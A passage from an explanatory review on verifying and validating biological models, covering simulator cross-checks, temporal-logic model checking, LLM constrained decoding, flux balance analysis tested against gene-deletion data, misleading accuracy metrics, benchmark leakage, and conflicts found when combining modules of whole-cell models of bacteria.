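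Of the models, 233 (51%) worked directly. The curators got another 40 working by correcting likely slips, such as a wrong sign or a misplaced decimal point, and 13 more with help from the original modellers. The other 169 (37%) never worked. The curators traced 99 of these failures to missing parameter values, missing starting concentrations or errors in the equations, but could not explain the other 70. They had asked the modellers for help with 90 models and received replies about 27.

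Even among the 66 models submitted in SBML, a standard file format, 29 did not work directly. Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher, because BioModels curators are less likely to pick a model that looks irreproducible.

People wrote all of these models, but an AI system could avoid most of these problems by delivering its model in a file that includes every value and simulation setting. A computer can then run the file in two different simulators and compare the results. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* calls this verification. If the results agree, the simulators have probably solved the equations correctly, but the equations may still be wrong.

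### Checking behaviour with temporal logic

Model checking, which computer scientists developed for circuits and software, tests how a model behaves over time. The user states a required behaviour in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". For a model of how cells respond to DNA damage, a biologist might require

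G (damage → F arrest)

Suppose the rule is that whenever the cell has DNA damage, it eventually stops dividing. The model checker explores every state the model can reach. If any sequence of states breaks the rule, the checker prints it.

Suppose a small model has three proteins, each either on or off. Damage switches on p53. p53 then switches on p21, which stops division, and Mdm2, which switches p53 off again. If the proteins can change one at a time in any order, the checker will find a sequence in which Mdm2 always shuts p53 off before p21 has responded, so the cell never stops dividing. Ordinary simulations could easily miss this sequence. A biologist can read its few steps and decide whether a real cell could behave that way or whether the model needs a rule about timing.

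The number of states limits the method. The heart muscle network that LLMs tried to rebuild has 106 components. If each were either on or off, the network would have 2¹⁰⁶ states, or about 8 × 10³¹. Model checkers can handle some very large models by grouping states, but not all. If concentrations vary continuously, modellers often check the rule on a sample of simulated runs instead, which estimates the probability that the rule holds but doesn't prove that it always does.

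Someone also has to write the model and the rule in a formal language. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested LLMs on a similar task, using a language for describing software systems, and they did badly. Each of 25 open-weight LLMs wrote 26 specifications. With the best prompting method, 26.6% had valid syntax, and almost none passed the model checker. GPT-5, tested separately, passed 26.9% of the time. Newer LLMs may do better, but mistakes in the rule are especially dangerous because they could allow a faulty model to pass.

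### Forcing valid syntax while the LLM writes

Constrained decoding prevents syntax errors instead of finding them afterwards. An LLM writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a checking program sets the probability to zero for every token that could not lead to a valid text. The LLM then chooses among the rest. For example, if a format requires a rate at the end of each reaction, the program blocks the closing semicolon until the LLM has written the rate.

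The checking program can itself contain errors. Bhat and colleagues found that a published design could let an LLM stop in the middle of an unfinished symbol. They fixed the design and proved the new version correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Enforcing valid syntax does not make the content more accurate. In *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models*, Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLM to turn written descriptions into reaction networks. It got up to 84.5% of 200 test cases right. Constrained decoding, in which a program blocks invalid syntax as the LLM writes, often made it slightly less accurate. They attribute this to new errors in meaning, such as swapping reactants and products. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) describes a general reason for such losses. The program checks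 only whether the text is valid so far, so it can lead the LLM to produce valid text that the LLM would otherwise have been unlikely to write.

A stricter version also checks meaning as the LLM writes. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) tests such a method on four formal languages, none of them biological. After each completed piece of a program, the method checks whether the program can still satisfy the language's rules of meaning, and makes the LLM try again if it cannot. One of the languages is for small programs that answer questions about images. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote these programs, syntax constraints raised the share that were valid from 93.1% to 99.8%, but the share that also obeyed the rules of meaning fell from 64.8% to 58.2%. Checking meaning during writing raised that second share to 77.0%. A similar system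 for biology could reject an unbalanced reaction as soon as the LLM had finished writing it.

### A consistent model of the wrong cell

Suppose an LLM adds two reactions to a consistent model of *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. One brings sucrose, or table sugar, into the cell along with a proton. The other splits sucrose into glucose and fructose:

C₁₂H₂₂O₁₁ + H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + C₆H₁₂O₆

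The model passes these automatic checks even though E. coli K-12 lacks the genes for using sucrose and cannot grow on it. The file is valid, the atoms balance, and both reactions can run without creating energy from nothing. Two simulators will give the same results, and a model checker will confirm that the modeled cell eventually grows whenever it has sucrose.

Real models can be just as consistent and still leave out much of what a cell does. CarveMe, one of the automated pipelines whose models were consistent in the MEMOTE study, builds metabolic models from genomes. In their *gapseq* paper, Zimmermann, Kaleta and Waschina (2021) compared CarveMe models with 10,538 laboratory tests for particular enzymes in 3,017 organisms. In 27% of the comparisons, the test had detected the enzyme and the model included it. In another 32%, the test had detected the enzyme but the model lacked it, so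 the models missed more than half of the detected enzymes.

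## Testing metabolic models against growth and gene-deletion data

A growth test would expose the faulty model that lets *E. coli* K-12 live on sucrose. Gene deletions allow thousands more such tests, because a genome-scale metabolic model also predicts gene essentiality, which is whether a cell needs a particular gene to grow under given conditions. These tests are validation because they compare the model with a real organism. Nobody has to read the model to run them, since a program can compare every prediction with a measurement.

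### How flux balance analysis predicts growth

The predictions come from flux balance analysis. With S again standing for the stoichiometric matrix and v for the list of reaction rates, which modellers call fluxes, the computer solves this problem:

maximise v_growth, subject to Sv = 0 and lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every reaction i

The condition Sv = 0 keeps every internal substance in balance. The limits lᵢ and uᵢ determine, for example, how fast the cell can take up glucose and whether a reaction can run backwards. The model represents growth as an artificial reaction that consumes amino acids, fats, DNA building blocks and other components in the proportions a real cell contains. The computer solves the problem by linear programming.

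*What is flux balance analysis?* (Orth, Thiele and Palsson, 2010) uses a metabolic model to predict how fast *E. coli* grows with and without oxygen. With glucose uptake capped at 18.5 millimoles per hour per gram of cells (dry weight) and oxygen uptake unlimited, the predicted growth rate was 1.65 per hour, or a doubling about every 25 minutes. Without oxygen, it fell to 0.47 per hour, or a doubling about every hour and a half. Both predictions agree well with experiments.

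To simulate a gene deletion, the program sets the flux of every reaction that depends on the gene to zero and solves the problem again. If growth falls to nearly zero, the model predicts that the gene is essential. Each reaction has a rule listing the genes it needs. If its enzyme consists of two different proteins, the rule joins their genes with "and", so losing either gene stops the reaction. If either of two enzymes can catalyze the reaction alone, the rule joins their genes with "or".

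### Two interchangeable enzymes

A toy network shows how an "or" can go wrong. A cell takes up a nutrient A at a rate v₁ of at most 10 units. Enzyme 1 converts A into B at the rate v₂, and enzyme 2 does the same at the rate v₃. The cell grows by using up B at the rate v₄. For A and B, the condition Sv = 0 gives

v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0

v₂ + v₃ − v₄ = 0

Adding the two lines gives v₄ = v₁, so the highest possible growth is 10, however the flux is split between the two enzymes. If gene 1 is missing, v₂ is zero, but v₃ can rise to 10, so growth stays the same and stops only if both genes are lost.

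Now suppose that the real cell has gene 2 but keeps it switched off.

| Genes deleted | Growth in the model | Growth in a cell with gene 2 switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Gene 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The model's reactions and gene list are all correct, but it still wrongly predicts the effect of deleting gene 1. This is because ordinary flux balance analysis leaves out gene regulation and assumes that the cell can use any enzyme it has a gene for.

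A real example is the *E. coli* gene *leuB*, which encodes an enzyme for making the amino acid leucine. The model iML1515 lists *dmlA* as a substitute. But Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data*, point out that the cell makes over 50 times more of the substitute when D-malate is present than on glucose or glycerol. Mutants without *leuB* therefore grow poorly on many foods where the model predicts growth.

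Bernstein and colleagues found eight genes with errors of this type, and regulation does not explain them all. The substitute for *metE* needs vitamin B12, which the medium may lack, and the substitute for *aroE* works less efficiently. The poor growth of mutants without *aroK* remains puzzling, because the substitute reportedly works 100 times better than the enzyme it replaces.

One remedy is to keep only the enzyme that the cell mainly uses. *Structural systems pharmacology* describes iML1428-iso, a version of iML1515 that does this for cells growing on glucose, and reports that it predicts the effects of gene deletions more accurately. This version may be wrong for cells growing on another food, where a different enzyme may dominate.

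Another remedy is to limit each flux by the amount of enzyme available, v ≤ k·E, where k·E is the top speed in the Michaelis–Menten equation. Massaiu, Pasotti and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of enzymatic data in Bacillus subtilis genome-scale metabolic model*, added 17 such limits to a model of that bacterium. The model then correctly predicted 2.5 times as many essential genes in central metabolism as before. The team had no protein measurements for the mutants and assumed that, apart from the deleted enzyme, they contained the same amount of each enzyme as normal cells. That assumption fails if a cell responds to losing one enzyme by making more of another.

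### How laboratories measure growth

Biologists can test deletions one at a time with the Keio collection, a set of *E. coli* strains that each lack a single gene, by growing each strain separately on a given food. The pooled method is faster because the mutants grow together. Researchers insert a short piece of DNA with its own barcode at a random place in each cell's genome, which usually disables any gene it lands in. They grow hundreds of thousands of these mutants in one flask and count the barcodes before and after. A gene has a low fitness score if mutants with that gene broken become rare. The scores for *E. coli* are on a logarithmic scale, where −2 means a fourfold drop compared with normal cells.

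To test which nutrients cells can use, many laboratories use Biolog plates, which have a different nutrient in each well and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Respiration does not always mean growth. Some bacteria, for instance, can draw energy from formate but cannot build cell material from its carbon. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their gapseq models in a similar way, by checking whether a model could extract electrons from a nutrient. The models falsely predicted use more often for formate than for any other nutrient.

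### Why accuracy misleads

*Rhodosporidium toruloides* is a yeast that stores large amounts of oil and might one day make biofuel from plant waste. In *Multi-Omics Driven Metabolic Network Reconstruction and Analysis of Lignocellulosic Carbon Utilization*, Kim, Coradetti and colleagues (2021) built a metabolic model of the yeast and compared the model with Biolog data. The Biolog plates covered 384 conditions, but the model could simulate only 116 because it didn't include the nutrients used in the others.

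| | Yeast grew | Yeast did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted growth | 76 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) |
| Model predicted no growth | 22 (false negatives) | 12 (true negatives) |

The model was right in 76 + 12 = 88 of 116 conditions, an accuracy of 75.9%. Kim and colleagues noted that an earlier *E. coli* model had also scored 75.9%, in 170 conditions. But the yeast grew in 98 of the 116 conditions, so always predicting growth would have been more accurate than the model, at 84.5%.

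The model still contains some information about the yeast. It correctly predicted 12 of the 18 conditions without growth, and the baseline missed all 18. The Matthews correlation gives credit for this, because it uses all four cells of the table. Its value is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcome and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the true and false positives and negatives, the formula is

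(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the yeast this gives

(76 × 12 − 6 × 22) / √(82 × 98 × 18 × 34) = 780 / 2,218 ≈ 0.35

For the baseline, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians count as 0 by convention. A correlation of 0.35 is modest, but better than the accuracy alone would suggest.

Kim and colleagues then added more of the plates' nutrients to the model and corrected errors that the comparison revealed. The new model could simulate 213 conditions, with an accuracy of 78.4% and a Matthews correlation of 0.493. They used the same kind of data to correct and score the model, so part of the improvement came from calibration.

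Their gene-deletion tests show a similar pattern. Corrections raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.6%, but the Matthews correlation rose only from 0.388 to 0.406. Of the 1,127 genes in the final test, 772 were not essential in any of the 27 conditions, and another 74 were essential in only some of them. A model that predicted every gene to be non-essential would therefore have been roughly 68% to 75% accurate.

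### iML1515 and its predecessors

The *E. coli* models do much better. According to *Current status and applications of genome-scale metabolic models*, iML1515 predicted gene essentiality with 93.4% accuracy on 16 carbon sources, such as glucose and acetate. Bernstein and colleagues got 93.8% from a different set of experiments on 25 carbon sources, counting a fitness score below −2 as no growth.

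*Improved Metabolic Models for E. coli and Mycoplasma genitalium from GlobalFit* gives the full counts for the previous E. coli model, iJO1366, on glucose. That model correctly predicted whether the deletion mutant would grow for 1,247 of 1,366 genes, or 91.3%. This accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Since 1,118 of the mutants grew, always predicting growth would have scored 81.8%. The Matthews correlation was 0.69, about twice that of the first yeast test, but the model missed 80 of the 248 essential genes, nearly a third.

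A model's accuracy can also rise without the model improving. Adding 134 genes that do nothing in the model or in the cell would raise iJO1366's accuracy from 91.3% to 92.1%, because the model would correctly predict that the cell can grow without each of them. Bernstein and colleagues used a similar calculation to choose a better score, the area under a precision–recall curve, which barely changes when such genes are added. To compute it, they ranked the experiments from most to least harmful deletion and measured how well the model's no-growth predictions clustered at the harmful end.

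Bernstein and colleagues used the new score to compare four *E. coli* models published between 2003 and 2017. Each newer model covered more of the tested genes but seemed less accurate than the one before.

### When the error lies in the experiment

Much of the apparent decline came from 21 genes for making vitamins and related helper molecules, including biotin and thiamin. The models predicted that mutants without these genes could not grow, because the medium contained none of these substances. In the experiments, the mutants grew well. The models seemed to be missing another way to make the vitamins.

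Bernstein and colleagues found a better explanation in how the pooled experiments work. A mutant that has just lost the ability to make a vitamin still has some left over, and each division halves the amount per cell. After five generations a cell has about 3% of the original amount, and after twelve about 0.02%. In a separate experiment that measured fitness at both times, mutants unable to make thiamin, pantothenate or NAD⁺ had slightly reduced fitness after five generations and greatly reduced fitness after twelve, which fits the idea that they were using up a leftover supply.

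Mutants unable to make biotin or tetrahydrofolate grew only slightly worse than normal even after twelve generations, by which time their own supply should have run out. They probably got these compounds, or their precursors, from other cells in the flask. An earlier study had found that the same mutants could grow on solid medium, where neighbouring colonies can feed them, but not alone in liquid.

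When Bernstein and colleagues added the vitamins to the simulated medium, all four models improved and the downward trend reversed. The newer models had scored worse partly because they correctly include more of these vitamins among the things a cell needs to grow, so their predictions conflicted more often with a misleading experiment.

This matters for any system that corrects models automatically. An algorithm that only fits the data could add a biotin-making reaction to an *E. coli* model. The model's score would rise, but it would then wrongly predict that the mutant can grow alone in a clean medium. Bernstein and colleagues warn that existing gap-filling programs, which add reactions until a model can grow, could make this mistake. An LLM that revises a model to raise its score could make it too.

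Experiments can also fail. Bernstein and colleagues left out the results for sucrose and mannitol because of known problems in preparing those media, and the database has since removed the sucrose data. Bartell, Blazier and colleagues (2017) report in *Reconstruction of the metabolic network of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that some screens of this bacterium found over 600 essential genes and others fewer than 200 in the same media. No model could agree with both results, because the lists differ by at least 400 genes, though many of these may have nothing to do with metabolism.

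### Data that shaped the model

Bartell and colleagues dealt with this problem by using only genes that two mutant screens had both found essential. This gave them more reliable data, but they used the same data to correct their models and to report a final accuracy of 91%.

The same problem has affected the *E. coli* models for longer. *Gap-filling analysis of the iJO1366 Escherichia coli metabolic network reconstruction* combined four sets of growth data from the Keio collection to find reactions that the model lacked. The 93.4% reported for its successor, iML1515, also comes from growing Keio mutants. The GlobalFit algorithm adjusts models to match growth and non-growth data simultaneously. More recently, *GEMsembler* tested combined models on the data that Bernstein and colleagues had used, alongside a version of iML1515 modified by hand to predict those data better. Correcting a model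 with good data usually improves it, but a high score from a new *E. coli* model is weaker evidence than it was twenty years ago, because the earlier models already incorporate so many of the test results.

Setting some experiments aside at random does not fully solve the problem. A gene that is essential on glucose is often essential on the other 24 carbon sources too, and Bernstein and colleagues found that correcting the model for one gene usually corrected all 25 of that gene's predictions. A random split would put some of a gene's experiments in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the model could score well by repeating results from the training set. A stricter test holds out every experiment on certain genes and certain carbon sources.

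Bernstein and colleagues applied this stricter test to a program trained to recognise, from simulated fluxes, where iML1515 wrongly predicts growth. On new genes and new carbon sources, the program did only somewhat better than chance, but it linked errors to large flows of hydrogen ions into or out of the cell. Flux balance analysis does not represent differences in concentration across a membrane, so it may allow flows that a real cell could not sustain. When the team fixed the hydrogen flow at a small outward value, the model then correctly predicted the experimental finding that the four succinate dehydrogenase genes are essential for growth on acetate. The method is useful for finding faults in a model too large to read, although a biologist still has to work out what the statistical link means.

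### Why *E. coli* and yeast

*IGM* (2026), which describes a method for adding gene-activity data to metabolic models, gives two reasons for choosing *E. coli* as its benchmark organism, a species whose data serve as a standard test. Biologists know *E. coli* well, and they have measured many of its internal fluxes by giving it food that contains a heavier form of carbon and tracing where the carbon goes. Measured fluxes are a stricter test than growth. In the toy network, every split between the two enzymes gives the same growth, so only a flux measurement could show which enzyme the cell uses.

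There are also large data sets for baker's yeast. *Model-driven analysis of experimentally determined growth phenotypes* compared predictions from flux balance analysis with the measured growth of 465 deletion mutants under 16 conditions. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* simulated deletions in families of duplicate genes, which are real counterparts of the two interchangeable enzymes.

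Using the same few species lets researchers compare methods directly, but it also leads them to use knowledge of those species in models of others. Massaiu and colleagues added limits for 17 enzymes to a model of *B. subtilis*, using speeds measured in *E. coli* for six of them. Kim and colleagues began their yeast model with reactions from published models of *E. coli*, baker's yeast, an alga, humans, mice and others. A new model can therefore resemble a benchmark organism more than the species it is meant to describe.

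### From one strain to many

The least demanding test of whether a model transfers is to apply it to other strains of the same species. Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues (2025), in *Rare metabolic gene essentiality is a determinant of microniche adaptation*, built models for 15,311 *E. coli* strains. They compared predictions for 850 genes in each of 12 strains, 10,200 predictions in total, with published deletion experiments. The accuracy was 93% and the Matthews correlation was 0.78. An earlier set of models for many strains had reached 80% accuracy, which is about what calling every gene non-essential would score on the new data.

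The models also predicted which carbon sources a strain can use, and 99% of these predictions were correct across 67 strains and 96 compounds. Always predicting "no growth" would have been correct about 63% of the time. Ardalani and colleagues had checked 59 of the strains in earlier work, and the predictions were about equally accurate for the eight they added, so the models transfer well within *E. coli*.

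The models do less well on rare genes, the subject of the paper. Ardalani and colleagues simulated over 22.4 million deletions and concluded that 41% of strains depend on at least one gene that few other strains have. The deletion experiments included 319 results for rare genes. The models predicted 95% of these correctly, but labeling every rare gene non-essential would have been correct for 93%. A rare gene was essential in 21 of the results, and the models identified only 6 of those. They never labeled a non-essential rare gene essential in these tests, so the true share of strains that depend on a rare gene could be higher than 41%. The 10,200 tested predictions are less than 0.05% of the simulated deletions, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the unusual cases.

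### From one species to another

Zimmermann and colleagues point out that developers had tested automatic model-building programs mainly on laboratory strains such as *E. coli* K-12 and *B. subtilis* 168. They tested three of these programs on 526 organisms and 48 carbon sources, making 1,795 comparisons. In about 60% of the comparisons, the organism could use the carbon source, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 60%. Their own program, gapseq, scored 76%, ModelSEED 66% and CarveMe 53%. These results are approximate because many traits in the reference database were inferred from the literature and from genomes rather than measured directly.

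The programs also did poorly on the "and" and "or" rules. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the rules with those in iML1515 for 59 reactions whose enzymes consist of several proteins. Only 19% matched in the gapseq model, 10% in the ModelSEED model and 6% in the CarveMe model. A wrong rule may not affect predicted growth in a normal cell, but it can reverse the prediction for a deletion. In deletion tests on five species, the hand-curated models usually did better than the automatic ones, but gapseq beat the curated models on most measures for *P. aeruginosa* and *Shewanella oneidensis*.

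A model that borrows from other species can miss part of an organism's metabolism, as happened with the yeast *R. toruloides*. The first version of its model predicted growth on glucose but not on xylose, a common sugar in plant waste that the real yeast can grow on. Adding the usual fungal pathway would have corrected that prediction, but Kim and colleagues measured gene activity, proteins and the fitness of mutants, and found that this yeast seems to use a different route. Mutants without the last enzyme of the usual pathway grew normally on xylose, while mutants without the corresponding enzyme of the other route did badly. Deleting single genes could distinguish the two pathways, but a growth test could not, because both let the yeast grow on xylose.

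### Related species as a stand-in

For many species there are no deletion data. In *A temperature-induced metabolic shift in the emerging human pathogen Photorhabdus asymbiotica*, Carter, Waterfield and colleagues (2024) built a metabolic model of this bacterium, which infects insects and sometimes people. They found no essentiality experiments for any species of *Photorhabdus*, so they used five other bacteria instead. For each gene, they checked whether the matching gene in the other species was essential. They also compared each of the five species with its own published model.

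| Species that supplied the data | Agreement with the *Photorhabdus* model | Agreement with the species' own model |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 86% | 91% |
| *B. subtilis* | 81% | 82% |
| *Yersinia pestis* | 76% | 68% |
| *Helicobacter pylori* | 65% | 52% |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 62% | 87% |

Carter and colleagues see the high agreement with *E. coli* as a sign of quality. It is some evidence of that, because closely related bacteria often need the same genes. But the *Photorhabdus* model also agrees better with the *Y. pestis* and *H. pylori* data than those species' own models do, though it can hardly be a better model of either species. A likely reason is that the comparison covers only genes that both species have, which may be easier to predict.

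The test is also partly circular, because Carter and colleagues filled gaps in the model by searching for genes that match those of related bacteria, including *E. coli*, *B. subtilis* and *Y. pestis*, and then tested the model against the same three species.

A stand-in species also cannot test the features that set the modeled species apart. Carter and colleagues added light to the products the model must make to grow, because every species of *Photorhabdus* has the genes for it. Unless the model has another source of light, it will predict that deleting those genes stops growth. But Carter and colleagues mention that *Photorhabdus* can live without them in the laboratory. *E. coli* doesn't glow, so comparing the model with *E. coli* genes would not reveal this error.

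### When an LLM has read the answers

An LLM may also have been trained on the published models and test data for a benchmark organism. The *E. coli* models are public, as are the fitness data and code that Bernstein and colleagues used, and the training data may include decades of papers about the same genes. If an LLM writes an *E. coli* model that predicts deletions well, it may have inferred the biology or reproduced iML1515. Tewari and colleagues had LLMs rebuild a small *E. coli* model, and the scores alone cannot show how much of it was recalled from training data.

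This may not matter to someone who only wants a model of *E. coli*, since a remembered reaction is as useful as any other if it is correct. It matters when people use the score to judge how well the LLM would do on a little-studied species. Held-out data also need a stricter definition here, because even if nobody used the measurements to adjust the model, the LLM may have read them before it wrote the first reaction.

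Researchers could check for this in several ways. They could replace the names of genes and substances with codes, as Duan and colleagues did in SciGym, though that also removes knowledge a biologist would rightly use. They could ask for a model of a less familiar strain, such as BW25113, the source of much of the public mutant data. BW25113 lacks several genes found in MG1655, the strain that iML1515 describes, so an LLM that included those genes would probably be copying the better-known model. The best check would be to measure new deletions after the LLM's training had ended, preferably in a species without a published model. That is expensive, because the species that appear least in LLMs' training data also tend to have the fewest mutants and the least experimental data, as *Photorhabdus* does.

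## Checking the modules of a whole-cell model and their combination

Growth and deletion data test a model's metabolism, but metabolism is only one of the 28 modules in the whole-cell model of *M. genitalium*. Each module covers one process, such as copying DNA or breaking down proteins, and researchers can run and test it separately. A specialist can therefore check one module without understanding the other 27. But modules that each pass their own tests can still give wrong results when run together.

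### One simulated second

Karr and colleagues assigned the genes to these modules, then built and tested each module separately. The modules use different mathematics depending on how much biologists know about each process. The metabolism module uses flux balance analysis, for example, while the modules for breaking down RNA and proteins remove molecules at random, at a set average rate.

The modules are connected through 16 shared variables that describe the state of the whole cell. These include the number of copies of each metabolite, RNA and protein, the cell's mass and shape, and its surroundings. For every simulated second, the program repeats three steps:

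1. It divides the available molecules among the modules.
2. It runs each module separately for one second.
3. It combines the results and updates the shared variables.

Suppose the cell has 1,000 molecules of ATP and three modules need 600, 500 and 400. One simple rule would give each module two thirds of what it needs, or 400, 333 and 267 molecules. Without such a rule, the modules could together use 500 more molecules than the cell has.

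This method assumes that the modules are roughly independent within each one-second step. In a real cell, the processes affect each other continuously. The model delays these effects until the next step, which does little harm if the shared quantities change slowly. *Data integration strategies for whole-cell modeling* describes an alternative, in which modellers merge the modules into a single system of differential equations and recalibrate it. This removes the delay, but requires every module to consist of differential equations.

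### Testing a module alone

A module needs inputs that the other modules normally supply. To test it alone, a modeller replaces the others with stand-ins that supply chosen values, a technique programmers call mocking. *Model testing*, part of an online introduction to whole-cell modelling, recommends testing each module this way before testing the combined model.

To test a module that simulates protein production, the modeller could supply a fixed number of ribosomes and plenty of amino acids and energy, then compare the output with measurements. *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (2016) gives the smaller example of an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane. The modeller applies a series of voltages to the simulated channel and compares the currents with those in a real one.

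These tests show how a module behaves with the inputs the modeller chose, but not whether the rest of the model will supply those inputs. In the *M. genitalium* model, DNA copying starts fast because the cell has a store of DNA building blocks. When the store runs out, copying slows to the rate at which metabolism makes new ones. Cells that start copying late have had longer to build up a store, so they copy faster and make up time. A test that held the building blocks at a constant level would have shown neither effect, because the module would have copied DNA at a steady speed.

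Running the whole model also revealed a gap in its energy budget. Karr and colleagues added up the energy used by all the modules and got only 44% of what growing cells had produced in experiments. The model may lack some processes that use energy, or real cells may waste a lot of it. In either case, each module could still be using the right amount of energy for its own process.

### Too few ribosomes to grow

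Macklin and colleagues built their *E. coli* model partly to find conflicts between measurements. They collected values from thousands of studies, put them into the model unchanged and simulated growth on glucose. The typical simulated cell took 125 minutes to double, whereas real cells take 44.

Growth depends heavily on RNA polymerases, which copy genes into RNA, and ribosomes, which build proteins from the instructions in some of that RNA. A cell has to double its supply of both before it divides, and it needs the existing ones to make more. Laboratories had separately measured how active the genes for polymerases and ribosomes are, how long their parts last and how efficiently the cell makes them. Researchers had accepted each measurement, but together the measurements implied too few polymerases and ribosomes to build a new cell in 44 minutes.

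The slow growth revealed a conflict among the model's values. To find it, the team used the 20,000 short simulations with randomly changed values. For each value, they compared average growth between runs where it was higher and runs where it was lower. The values with the largest effects mostly concerned ribosomes, RNA polymerase and the enzymes that break down RNA. One metabolic gene, *cdsA*, also stood out.

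Increasing only ribosomes or only RNA polymerase was not enough to correct the doubling time, but increasing both was. Someone who tested each correction separately might have rejected both.

Many parameter changes could have produced more ribosomes and RNA polymerases, so the team needed a reason to choose one. They looked for parameters that varied between experiments, had a strong enough effect on growth, and led to realistic numbers of both. The best candidates were the rates at which the cell copies the genes for ribosomes and RNA polymerases into RNA. The team replaced the measured rates with rates calculated from the 44-minute doubling time. The rates for RNA polymerase genes roughly doubled. Some ribosomal genes needed more than three times their original rate, while others needed less. The team also lowered the rates of all other genes to about 89% of their original values to keep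 the total amount of RNA the same.

The corrected model's match with the doubling time is therefore only calibration. Its match with the measured numbers of ribosomes and polymerases is better evidence, because the team had not used those numbers to build the original model. But they used them to choose the correction, so that match is not a fully independent test either.

The corrected model also matched the RNA content of cells and the speed of their ribosomes in three environments. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Ahn-Horst, Mille and colleagues (2022) explain in *An expanded whole-cell model of E. coli links cellular physiology*, the earlier model used fixed ribosome speeds from the literature and had the ratio of RNA to protein built in. Their expanded version calculates both from the state of the cell, and the ratio still followed the known trend, even with nutrient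 mixtures they had not used for calibration.

The expanded model predicted average growth less accurately than the old one. On glucose without added amino acids, its cells took 52.4 minutes to double and the old model's took 47.7, compared with 37.7 in the measurements Ahn-Horst and colleagues used. But the variation between cells became much more realistic. The expanded model is also easier to prove wrong, because fewer of its results were fixed in advance.

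### Conflicting enzyme measurements

Macklin and colleagues found a second conflict in metabolism. They had collected 639 values that limit the speed of 404 reactions. With all these limits in place, the simulated cell used glucose too inefficiently to grow at the known rate. Removing the limits on two enzymes helped, but two simulated fluxes still disagreed with measurements.

The team narrowed the search to eight reactions and tried all 256 (2⁸) combinations of keeping or removing their limits. Every combination that agreed well with both the measured fluxes and the cell's use of glucose left out the same four limits. The search was practical only because there were so few reactions, since 20 would have required testing more than a million combinations.

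One of the four limits was for NADH dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the cell membrane. A newer, more sensitive measurement of its speed, which the team had not used in the model, was about 23 times higher than earlier ones. This was closer to the speed the model needed, so the older measurements were probably too low. Enzymes in membranes are notoriously hard to measure outside the cell.

### Predicting how long proteins last

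The combined data also led to new predictions. In a steadily growing population, the average cell makes each protein as fast as it loses it. Let m be the number of RNA copies of the protein's gene, k the number of proteins made from each copy per minute, and P the number of protein molecules. The cell loses protein through breakdown at the rate δ and through growth at the rate μ, because growth spreads the existing molecules over more cells. This gives

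k · m = (μ + δ) · P

Macklin and colleagues compared the two sides using protein counts they had held out when building the model. For 85% of the proteins, the sides agreed within a factor of ten. For the rest, the team suspected errors in δ, which usually came from the N-end rule instead of a measurement. This rule of thumb estimates a protein's half-life, the time in which half its molecules break down, from the amino acid at one end.

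The team chose six of the proteins that did not fit. The equation implied that three lasted much longer than the two minutes the rule predicted, and that the other three broke down in much less than the predicted ten hours. Laboratory measurements confirmed the equation's prediction for all six. Six is a small sample, but the rule is usually accurate, so finding six exceptions by chance would be surprising.

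The same analysis explained the problem with *cdsA*. *E. coli* cannot live without this gene's enzyme, yet in many simulations the enzyme disappeared and the cell made too little of the fats it needs for its membrane. Under the N-end rule, the enzyme had a half-life of two minutes. But the team found plenty of it still present 24 hours after they had stopped cells from making more, so they changed the half-life to ten hours. In a cell that doubles every 44 minutes, this raises the expected number of enzyme molecules about 21-fold, and the simulated cells grew normally. Artificially increasing the gene's activity had also restored growth, but without correcting the half-life.

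Some odd results were not errors. In the simulations, the cell copied more than half of its genes into RNA less than once per life cycle, and 23 essential proteins were sometimes missing. One was an enzyme for making folate, a vitamin the cell needs. The cell survived without it for a while by using up its store of folate compounds, then quickly rebuilt the store when the enzyme returned. Other researchers have found that the amounts of small molecules in bacteria can vary this widely.

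### Errors between modules

The 2020 model left out a process that contained another conflict. Ribosomes receive amino acids from small molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs), which enzymes reload after each use. The model assumed that ribosomes always had enough amino acids. Choi and Covert (2023) added the reloading step in *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli confirms that in vitro tRNA aminoacylation measurements*. They collected 131 measurements of the enzymes' speeds, used the highest for each enzyme and assumed that all of them worked at full capacity.

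Even with these generous assumptions, the average doubling time rose from 48.8 to 150 minutes. Choi and Covert estimated that the enzymes must work 7.6 times faster on average than the measurements indicated. Two other researchers had suspected such a problem almost 40 years earlier. The 2020 model skipped this process, so its correct growth rate could not reveal the problem.

Reloading tRNAs also shows how a connection between two modules can fail. *E. coli* reloads each tRNA between 1.8 and 8.1 times per second. Suppose one module loads the tRNAs and another uses them, and the two run separately in one-second steps. A tRNA that delivers its amino acid cannot be reloaded until the next step, so it can deliver at most one amino acid per second. The simulated cell will run short of loaded tRNAs even if both modules are correct.

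Choi and Covert write that giving the cell extra tRNAs helped make the *M. genitalium* model work. Shorter time steps would also help but would make the simulation take longer. Their own model calculates tRNA loading and use together. Testing the loading and use modules separately would not have revealed the problem, because it comes from how the program connects them.

### How small risks add up

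Suppose each of the 28 modules has a 98% chance of being right, and errors in different modules are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

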